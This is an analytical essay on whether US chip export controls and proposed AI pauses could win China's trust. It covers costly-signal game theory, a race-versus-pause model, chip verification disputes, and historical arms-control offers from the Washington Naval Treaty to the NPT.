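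Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had between ten and a hundred times more compute than Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The controls are only one cause of this gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, were also short of capital. That limits how many chips they can buy even where sales are legal.

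Enforcement seems to matter a great deal. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But Chinese companies also found other sources, and in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just below the limits, mostly made for gaming and design.

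The clearest signs of delay come from late 2026. In June, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said a Chinese company would match Claude Fable before early 2027. By late November, Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites anonymous sources who say that defences against distillation were partly responsible and that the new rule on remote access could delay the model into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay up to late November. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like one three or four times its size.

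Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to train on rented chips abroad. It has released a major model about every six months, and one person familiar with the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tencent has also said its model training will slow. These are forecasts, and companies have reasons to sound worried if they want Washington to relent or Beijing to help.

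Rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP's figures in Hindustan Times. On IFP's conversion, losing a quarter of its compute would set China back only one to two months if every developer lost the same share. Moonshot's forecast is far worse because the loss would fall mainly on companies like it, and because the lost chips are the ones Chinese companies use for their largest training runs. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that blocking distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on remote compute would do more damage to the next flagships.

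### Have they made China build its own?

Chip controls have also pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and ways of saving compute. DeepSeek and Z.ai are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, Alibaba expects to train more of its models on chips from its own subsidiary, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Distilling US models is also a partial substitute for compute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry with Beijing's encouragement, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chip controls can therefore increase the follower's reliance on the leader's models.

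Some of the shift towards Chinese chips would have happened even without US export controls. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, which Washington is willing to sell, so that Chinese companies will buy domestic alternatives. Beijing is clearly pursuing self-sufficiency for its own reasons, though one of them is presumably the fear of losing access later.

So far, the alternatives don't come close to replacing what China would lose. The memory maker CXMT has started producing a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Chinese-made memory went into about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical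 year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

Whether the controls eventually backfire depends on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows once it has a protected market. In the worked example, two years of controls raise the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's from 3 to 9. The follower would have to increase its compute about 4.3-fold a year to bring the ratio back to 3 within another three years, while the leader kept tripling its own. That would be a remarkable recovery, but if domestic factories supplied the chips for it, the United States could no longer slow the follower by refusing to sell it chips.

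## What can a state that is behind infer about the proposer's motives?

A chip ban has the same effect on China whether American officials fear AI or want China to be weaker. The motive still matters to China because it affects what the United States will do later. A government that fears AI might lift the ban once China accepted a cap, and would probably keep its side of the agreement even where inspectors couldn't check. A government that wants *containment*, which means limiting a rival's power, might do neither. Official statements don't settle the question, since either kind of government would say it was worried about safety. Chinese officials can learn more by asking which offers a government seeking containment would refuse to make.

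### Offers that only one kind of leader would make

A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a motive because a party without that motive wouldn't accept the loss or risk involved. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) used game theory to show that two trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. This condition is plausible because a state that would rather return cooperation than exploit it has more to gain from cooperating.

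As an invented example, suppose the leader is one of two kinds. One fears AI and values the lower risk from mutual restraint at 10, while the other wants to contain the follower and values the lower risk at only 2. Either kind gains 3 if the follower slows down.

Suppose the leader either fears AI or wants to contain the follower. A spread control slows the follower and costs the leader 1 in lost sales, which leaves either kind of leader with a net gain of 2, assuming for simplicity that the control doesn't affect the risk from AI. Both kinds would impose it, so the follower learns nothing about which one it faces. Mutual restraint slows the follower and also lowers the risk, so it is worth 13 to the leader that fears AI and 5 to the leader that wants containment. If the leader had to give up something worth between 5 and 13 in return, only the one that fears AI would offer mutual restraint.

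| Offer | Cost to the leader | Net gain if it fears AI | Net gain if it wants containment | What the follower learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread control | 1 | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Cheap mutual restraint | 4 | 9 | 1 | Nothing |
| Expensive mutual restraint | 8 | 5 | −3 | The leader fears AI |
| The same restraint with export controls added | 4 | 9 | 1 | Nothing |
| Very expensive mutual restraint | 14 | −1 | −9 | Neither kind makes this offer |

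In the fourth row, most of the leader's original loss of 8 is the lead it gives up. The export controls add a loss of 1 but preserve 5 worth of that lead, so the whole package leaves the leader with a loss of 4. A leader that wants containment would now be happy to propose it, so the offer would no longer be informative. If the loss from restraint had been 12, the same controls would have reduced it to 8, and the offer would still have been informative. Adding export controls to a cap therefore doesn't always make it uninformative, and the follower has to work out how much the leader would still lose.

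KPBS quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's September essay, which proposed a package of pacing and chip controls, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The newspaper might have written that about any American proposal. But even an impartial reader would have had trouble inferring Amodei's motive from the package, because the controls were meant to reduce the disadvantage a slowdown would create for the United States.

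Real signals are weaker than the one in the table, because the follower doesn't know exactly how much the leader would lose under a cap. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the leader fears AI, and a 25% chance that a leader that wanted containment would make the same offer, perhaps because it secretly expected to lose little. If the offer comes, they should raise their estimate that the leader fears AI to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 63%.

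Even a perfect signal that the leader fears AI wouldn't rule out a wish to hold the follower back, since a government can have both motives.

Theorists disagree about how often a suitable signal exists. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, some argue that states must assume the worst about one another, while others argue that a well-meaning state can always find a gesture costly enough to be believed but not too costly to risk. The example leaves plenty of room for such a gesture because the two kinds of leader value lower risk very differently, at 10 and 2. If a leader that wanted containment valued it at 9, only a cost between 12 and 13 would distinguish the two kinds. That could happen if AI became so obviously dangerous that everyone feared it. A state that is behind could then infer less about motives from an offer of restraint, but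 even a hostile leader would have a strong reason to keep to it.

A leader that worries about being cheated can start with measures at home. Compulsory audits of its own laboratories burden it whatever the follower does, and give the follower little to exploit. A domestic limit on the speed of AI development is a stronger signal because the leader gives up more, but it is also riskier because the follower may not slow down.

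### A model of when the follower would join a pause

Reassurance is useful only if the follower would join a pause with a leader it trusted. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when it would. This is the preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that Sinha used against Amodei. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible, and four parameters decide what is in their interest:

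- The *capability gap* is how far the leader is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 2.5 means that losing control is two and a half times as bad as winning is good.
- *Technological uncertainty* is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

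A state that races has a better chance of beating a rival that pauses. But if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it has built, which would be ruinous for both states.

Depending on the parameters, the two states are in one of four situations. In Safe Harmony, both pause because the danger outweighs anything they could win. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each pauses if it is confident that the other will, but races if it expects the other to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Costly signals are most useful in Trust, where the only obstacle to a pause is doubt that the other state will pause too.

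The appendix gives formulas for the thresholds in terms of P, the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the paper's units), the follower will join a pause when C is at least 5.18P − 1. The leader will pause, even if the follower races, when C is at least 19.7(1 − P) − 1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Follower joins a pause if C is at least | Leader pauses alone if C is at least | Result when C is 2.5 |
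|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 | Preemption |
| 88% | 3.6 | 1.4 | Subversion |

A wider gap therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Amodei's argument that a longer lead would let the United States slow down fits the third column, and the objection that chip controls make China harder to persuade fits the second. The gap matters less as the danger grows, and once C passes about 4.2, the follower would join the leader's pause however far behind it was.

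Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that Subversion ends when the follower's own perception of the danger rises, not when its chip supply falls, but in the model both states face the same cost. Chips matter only through the capability gap, which combines computing power with research progress and GDP. The preprint doesn't discuss cutting the follower's chip supply, so the point about supply is Sinha's own inference. If chip controls widen the gap, the formulas support a stronger claim, that the controls would make the follower less willing to pause. Sinha also calls the 15% risk a survey median, but Roussel and colleagues present it as their own estimate, informed by surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%.

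The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single rational actor that chooses only once, with no middle option such as racing more carefully. They also assume that both states know how bad a loss of control would be, so neither has to guess how much the other fears it. The model can therefore indicate when a follower would accept a pause, but not what the follower should infer from being offered one.

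Under the model's "pause", both states still end up competing to build superintelligence, but safely, and the leader keeps its advantage. In the bottom row of the table, a follower that joined the pause would have a 12% chance of winning. It would have much more reason to accept a cap on both states that let it catch up first.

### Why a follower might distrust a genuine cap

The follower could have good reasons to hesitate even if the leader offered to limit its own laboratories, and some of those reasons would remain if the follower knew the leader was sincere.

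The timing of a proposal is one reason to suspect the proposer's motives. States tend to favor a limit when they are ahead, because that is when it protects them most. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column, describes a meeting in Beijing at which its American author brought up US-Soviet nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The leader can't change the fact that it is ahead, but it can propose a ceiling that visibly constrains it, such as one below the training runs its companies have already planned.

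A freeze preserves the leader's advantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) think China will never accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. A common level would meet this objection, but the leader would lose its whole lead in model quality, which Washington is unlikely to accept. The two sides might compromise, for example on a freeze for the leader and a slow, scheduled rise for the follower.

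States with equal models may still differ in their power to build the next ones. If the cap collapses, the country with more chips will pull ahead fastest. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a simple model of this kind of breakout. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing one is worth 0, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.9 × 2 × the chance of winning, so a state gains by breaking it if that chance is above 56%. If the other side would notice quickly, the chance might be close to 50%, and both states would comply.

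That 50% suits two states of similar strength. A leader with several times as many chips might expect to win a race well over half the time, even if the follower detected its breakout on the first day. Declaring stocks would help, because each side would know how many chips the other had and could notice if some went missing, but it wouldn't reduce the leader's stock. A follower might reasonably also ask for a limit on new chips during the cap, or for some existing ones to be switched off.

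The leader has an interest in taking this worry seriously. Bauschard warns that China might see an overwhelming American advantage as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before such an advantage became permanent.

Chip controls continue to harm the follower after they are lifted. In the earlier worked example, two years of controls raised the leader's compute from 3 times the follower's to 9 times. Lifting the controls would restore the follower's growth rate, but the leader would still have 9 times as much compute. A promise of relief at the end of a long agreement is therefore worth much less than relief that starts early.

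One answer is to relax the controls in stages. The leader might license some chips when the follower registers its large data centres, and more after a year of clean inspections. It could start by renting out computing power, which it can cut off if the follower cheats, and later sell chips, which it can't take back. The schedule would need legal force. Washington changed course on Nvidia's H20 chip within months in 2025, so Chinese officials have little reason to plan around an informal assurance. The two sides could also relax their restrictions in step, since China responded to American controls with its own curbs on exports of critical minerals, as *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) notes.

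Many of the promises so far come from companies. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Anthropic's delay is a costly signal of a kind, because the company had been publicly traded for eleven days and was moving dozens of engineers from building capabilities to work on safety and security.

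The delay tells us something about Anthropic but very little about the American government. Smaller research projects also continued throughout, and Anthropic used some of the time to make its weights harder to steal, which a Chinese reader could count as a control on the spread of AI. Amodei says only law can make compliance widespread. A law would show that the government was also willing to accept the disadvantages of delay, but a later Congress could repeal it, so a state that is behind would probably want a treaty as well.

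### Inspection and the H20 dispute

Inspection can reveal as much about a country's weaknesses as about its compliance. A state that is behind is likely to refuse it if the leading state designs the equipment, reads the results and keeps its own sites closed. China has already had a similar dispute with an American company.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chips. The agency was concerned that someone could use them to track the chips or shut them down from abroad. It pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. Its announcement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors,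 and a few days later its chief security officer wrote that building in kill switches would help hackers.

The agency may have had other motives, since Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and a security scare about American ones serves that aim. But the worry wasn't absurd. Congress was considering the Chip Security bill, which Amodei now supports and which would make exported chips confirm their location. The features that would enforce an export ban also resemble those that would verify a cap. Proving that a chip took no part in a forbidden training run requires the chip to record what it does and send the record to somebody. Beijing might find it hard to distinguish an American-designed chip of that kind from one with the back door that the agency described.

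Washington made its motives harder to read at about the same time. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, a deal that Lawfare discussed with three former officials and think-tank researchers. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed in Chinese hands, so a Chinese official could conclude that the security argument had been a pretext, or that the administration cared more about money than security. Either conclusion could make China less willing to accept American-built inspection equipment.

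Reciprocal verification would mean Chinese monitors in American data centres on the same terms as American monitors in Chinese ones. The two countries would develop the equipment together, publish the designs, and let each side pick devices at random to take apart. These steps wouldn't rule out every hidden feature in something as complicated as an AI chip, so simpler tools, such as power meters and cameras, might be easier to agree on. If the leader opened its own sites, that would also be evidence that it wants more than containment, since a government interested only in containment would gain little from a cap and would hate to let Chinese inspectors into its best laboratories.

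### Trading chips and benefits for compliance

The leader can also offer the follower benefits in return for accepting limits. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the best-known proposal of this kind. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, named it after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to a common safety standard, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and keeping non-members from undercutting the agreement, partly through controls on chips and cloud computing. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software.

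The benefits could include subsidised use of advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training for local experts, or cash. O'Keefe thinks recipients should take the lead in deciding what they want. He notes that some in the Global South feel earlier programmes of this kind, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, fell short of their aims.

The KU Leuven model is one reason to expect sharing to help. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the winner takes everything, the follower joins a pause only if C is at least 3.6. If sharing lowers the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the threshold falls to 2.2. Sharing can also make the leader's offer evidence of its motives again. In the invented example, export controls reduced the leader's loss from making the offer to 4. If the leader also had to hand over benefits worth 3, its loss would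 be 7, and a leader that wanted containment would no longer make the offer.

O'Keefe sees a risk that a member could take its share of chips or model weights and then leave. He therefore wants benefits that are useful to the recipient but that it would lose if it defected. Access to a model on somebody else's servers is one such benefit, because the provider can quickly end it. The recipient may dislike depending on the provider's goodwill. If it receives chips or weights instead, the leader bears the risk that it will defect and keep them. A treaty could divide the risk between the two sides, for instance by letting a joint body decide when to cut off access, but I don't think any treaty could remove it.

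The scheme's founding members would be the United States and its democratic allies, and O'Keefe says it might at first resemble COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls against communist states. That is unlikely to reassure Beijing. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit non-democracies such as China, but concedes that leaving China out would seriously weaken the agreement if China builds its own chip industry. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", and a smaller state that receives such an offer may wonder whether Washington is trying to make AI safer or to gain an ally.

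The usual objection to trading chips for restraint is that it gives away leverage. If the United States let China catch up in compute first, China would be well placed to race and would have less reason to agree to a pause. RANE (2025), a risk-analysis firm, predicted that easing controls would encourage China to ask for more. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to restrict trade until China accepts a mutual deal.

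This is a good argument against lifting controls in the hope of a friendly response. It is much weaker against an exchange in which each shipment follows a step that inspectors have confirmed, because the United States keeps the rest of its leverage until China takes the next step. Threats also don't help China judge American motives, because either kind of leader would be glad to threaten a rival into slowing down. A threat might therefore get China to sign without persuading it that the United States would keep its word.

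Leverage can also run out. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if China's chip production grows slowly, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 under strict enforcement, and 5 times as much under a more transactional policy. If China's production grows quickly, the ratios would be 5 and 3. Access to American chips would then be worth far less to China, and so would an American promise to restore it.

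China may already value that access less than it did. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year. That share is a poor guide to what China would buy if it could, though, because both governments have been keeping American chips out. Export controls also barely came up at the September summit, although Xi had regularly raised them with President Biden. But the US trade representative said controls involving national security were "off the table", so Washington wasn't offering the trade.

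The Korea Times commentary *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues against any package deal, on the grounds that existential risks shouldn't become bargaining chips. It proposes that each side instead show the other what it fears about AI and what it is doing about it. This is easier to start than a package deal and would give both governments better evidence about motives, but it doesn't compensate a state that is behind for giving up development.

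The Center for American Progress argues that an agreement needs mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is probably right for terms that inspectors can check, such as the number of chips in a declared data centre, because a follower can rely on those whatever the leader's motives are. The argument is less convincing for limits on research or on the private use of finished models, where a leader could cheat for months before anyone noticed.

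## How did states that were behind read earlier arms-control offers?

Leading states made comparable offers about battleships in 1921 and about nuclear weapons several times after 1945. States that were behind answered in public, but their archives sometimes show that officials told one another something different in private.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building *capital ships* (battleships and battle cruisers) and scrap many of those they had. The United States and Britain led, and Japan was third. In February 1922 the three signed a treaty with France and Italy, reproduced in The World and Japan's *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), that set these limits on total tonnage.

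| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan could therefore have 60% of the American tonnage in both classes. The limits on individual ships were the same for every country: no new capital ship over 35,000 tons and no gun over 16 inches. In the terms used for AI, the treaty set a level cap for individual ships and something close to a freeze in place for fleets.

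The leading states gave up a good deal. All the signatories abandoned their capital-ship programmes, apart from agreed replacements and a few exceptions, and the United States had been building on a scale that neither Britain nor Japan wanted to match. In the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes defended the ratio as based on existing strength, counting unfinished ships, and wrote that a strict calculation would have given Japan nearer 50%.

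Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the plan in principle. The Spectator (1921) reported that he said Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. But his experts wanted Japan to have 70% of the American tonnage. Japanese planners estimated that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times. The American navy made much the same assessment, which is why the American delegation held out for 60%, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

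Kato also had to justify 60% to the Japanese public. According to minutes quoted in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from 1936, he asked Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, how he could do so, and said it would help if the United States stopped fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Hughes first suggested instead that either country could build fortifications, but the other could then leave the naval treaty. They eventually agreed on Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific, though not in Hawaii.

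The United States gave up little with this concession. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Hughes expected Congress to refuse money for big bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. But the concession was valuable to Japan, because an American fleet without those bases would have trouble fighting so far from home. The article concludes that the bargain left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Such a small sacrifice was weak evidence of American intentions, but it made an inferior ratio tolerable to Japan.

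Historians mostly attribute Japan's acceptance to money and diplomacy. Hattori (2021), in *The Russo-Japanese War, World War I and the Washington Naval Conference*, writes that Kato weighed the burden of naval spending and the value of good relations with the United States. Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the treaty would leave "a little surplus for the future". An American naval writer, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), says that Japan risked isolation if it refused even to attend. Japan's realistic alternative was to race a much richer country, and it would probably have fallen further behind.

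The ratio became harder to defend over time. In 1930, during talks on smaller warships, another Admiral Kato called 70% the minimum compatible with national security, according to a U.S. State Department telegram. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Its ambassador said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and did not intend to build up its navy. He also told reporters that Japan would scrap half its navy if the three powers accepted a common maximum, according to Papers Past's *Full Security*. Japan was now asking for an equal cap instead of a freeze. The United States answered, in a statement reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), that countries should have equal security, which didn't require equal fleets.

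It is hard to know how seriously Japan meant its offer. Navy papers from October 1934, in UBC Library's *Official Announcements Concerning Foreign Relations* (1943), instructed officials to present the case by calling the ratio discriminatory, arguing that the strongest powers should cut first, and reassuring the Japanese public that it need not fear a building race. The navy then built its giant Yamato-class battleships in secret.

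But opposition to arms limits grew among Japanese naval officers through the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff, as Asada (1993) traced from naval records in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*. Japan's failure to win a 70% ratio had alienated much of the navy, according to The Japan Society's review of Asada's later book. Kato Tomosaburo, who had kept the opponents in check, died in 1923. Takahashi went on resisting naval spending until rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

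### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction," he told the commission (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would take control of nuclear production and research everywhere and send inspectors into every country. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use a veto to protect itself from punishment. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and on paper it required more of the leading state than most arms-control offers have.

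The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps and to who would be in charge. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months, leaving most of the control system until later. On 24 July he rejected the American plan. Under that plan, a new authority would have decided by majority vote outside the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could count on the majority, as Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out in an account that favours the Soviet side.

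Each plan's order of steps put most of the risk on one country. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its nuclear work while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Under either plan, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, so the United States could have rebuilt its arsenal faster than the Soviet Union could have built one.

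Some Americans expected a long nuclear monopoly, and Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021) claims that Washington was counting on one. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led wartime research, thought the lead would last only three or four years. They wanted international control for that reason, and their ideas shaped the report on which Baruch based his plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A leader that expects to lose its lead soon has a selfish reason to offer a limit, but the offer can still be sincere.

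The Soviet Union might have refused inspections even if the United States had destroyed its bombs first. It was already working urgently on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. The introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

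### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

By 1963 the Soviet Union was one of the states making the offer. That July it agreed with the United States and Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The treaty required the three powers that drafted it to give up a kind of test they had carried out hundreds of times, but it let them test underground, and they continued to do so.

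The rule applied to every state but was much harder on a newcomer. A state's first bomb was easiest to test in the open air, while the three powers already had data from earlier tests and knew how to carry out new ones underground.

China, which was still working on its first bomb, denounced the treaty within a week. In *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), the Chinese government again called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and an attempt to protect three countries' monopoly. China had warned the Soviet government in advance not to accept obligations on China's behalf, according to a paper in the University of Maryland collection. China regarded the decision to make nuclear weapons as a sovereign right.

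China answered with a broader proposal, published in Peking Review (1963), that all countries completely prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons and that their heads of government meet to discuss this. Like Gromyko's proposal in 1946, it would have required the leading states to give up their weapons and required very little of the state that was behind. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and said it had been compelled to do so.

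China had decided to build a bomb well before the test ban, so the treaty didn't cause its programme. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, told German journalists in 1958 that China would make one, and by China's account the Soviet Union cancelled an agreement to help in 1959. But the treaty gave China good reason to believe that the Soviet Union, its former ally, now wanted to keep it from getting the bomb. France, an American ally, also refused to sign, so hostility to the United States can't fully explain the refusals.

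Other states that were further behind read the same treaty differently. In August 1963 Chen Yi urged Pakistan's ambassador to help expose the treaty as a "fraud", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). Another document in the University of Maryland collection shows that Pakistan told China it intended to sign anyway, with a statement calling for a ban on underground tests and the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. Pakistan had no bomb to test, so it gave up little by accepting the ban.

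China still refused to join after its first nuclear test. In 1966 the People's Daily wrote that China would not join under any circumstances, and it dismissed an American approach about a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first as another fraud, according to Papers Past's *Limited Test Ban*.

Thirty years later China did accept a ban on all nuclear tests. In its *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry defends the country's 1963 position but also stresses that China helped negotiate the comprehensive ban from beginning to end and signed it right after the United States in September 1996. China may have been more willing to accept this ban because it had helped draft it and because it had already completed dozens of tests, the last of them that July.

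### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, is the closest of the four to a control on spread. It defines a *nuclear-weapon state* as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections to verify this. In return, they are entitled to civil nuclear technology.

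The five nuclear powers didn't have to give up a single warhead. India objected to this imbalance, although in March 1967 its government was still telling the Indian Parliament (1967) that it would sign a treaty that wasn't discriminatory and led towards disarmament. Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, an internal Indian note, lists four public objections:

1. The treaty did nothing to stop the growth of existing arsenals.
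2. It had no real link to disarmament.
3. It would hamper other countries' peaceful use of nuclear energy.
4. It imposed inspections only on countries without nuclear weapons.

The third objection was partly about peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. M. C. Chagla, India's foreign minister, complained in Geneva that the treaty would deny them to other states. NonPro Archive's *Pages 175-176 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023) summarises the report of his remarks. A device that can dig a harbour is close to a bomb, so meeting this demand for civil technology would have kept a military option open. India set off what it called a peaceful explosion in 1974.

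*NPT@50* (IDSA, 2020), a study from an Indian defence institute, says Indians usually attribute the refusal to the treaty's discrimination, while recent scholarship also cites domestic pressure for a bomb after China's tests. The study treats Husain's note as evidence that India had decided against the treaty well before the American and Soviet delegations prepared their joint draft. The note also discusses how to present India's objections if the great powers kept pressing. Nine days after the note, P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, advised judging the treaty by India's own interests (*Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar, 1968). He also recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was unequal. Fairness and interest were both reasons to refuse, so it is difficult to say how much each mattered.

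Most other governments accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a debate recorded in United Nations (1968), the Soviet delegate said that a great many delegations fully supported it. The treaty now has about 190 members. Many of them had no wish or ability to build a bomb, so they gave up little by joining and gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either.

China had also condemned the treaty, but it joined in 1992. Because it had tested before the deadline, it could join as a nuclear-weapon state and keep its arsenal. India first tested after the deadline, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to disarm. An Indian representative quoted in domain-b's *Joining nuclear ban treaty out of question, India reiterates at UN meet* ruled out joining "as a non-nuclear weapon state". Yet NDTV reports that India told the UN it supports non-proliferation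 and has voluntarily stopped testing. A state can refuse to sign a treaty it considers unequal and still behave much as the treaty requires on some points.

### Who paid, who drafted and who accepted

| Offer | Main cost to the leaders | Main cost to those behind | Their part in the drafting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Ships and building plans | Their own ships, and a fixed inferior ratio | Japan bargained and won Article XIX | Japan signed, then left after 14 years |
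| Baruch Plan | Monopoly, but only after controls | Inspection and an end to their own programmes | The Soviet Union had a seat, but the plan was American | The Soviet Union refused |
| Partial test ban | Tests above ground | The easiest route to a first bomb | China had none | China refused, but many others signed |
| NPT | Promises about transfers and disarmament | The right to build a bomb, and inspections | India sat on the negotiating committee | India refused, but most others joined |

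States that were behind did not accept offers simply because the leader would also give something up. The United States offered to give up its bombs in 1946 and did give up atmospheric tests in 1963, and each time the nearest follower turned down the deal. The NPT required much less of the leaders and won far more members. States far from having a bomb had less to lose by joining than those that were close to one or had a dangerous neighbour.

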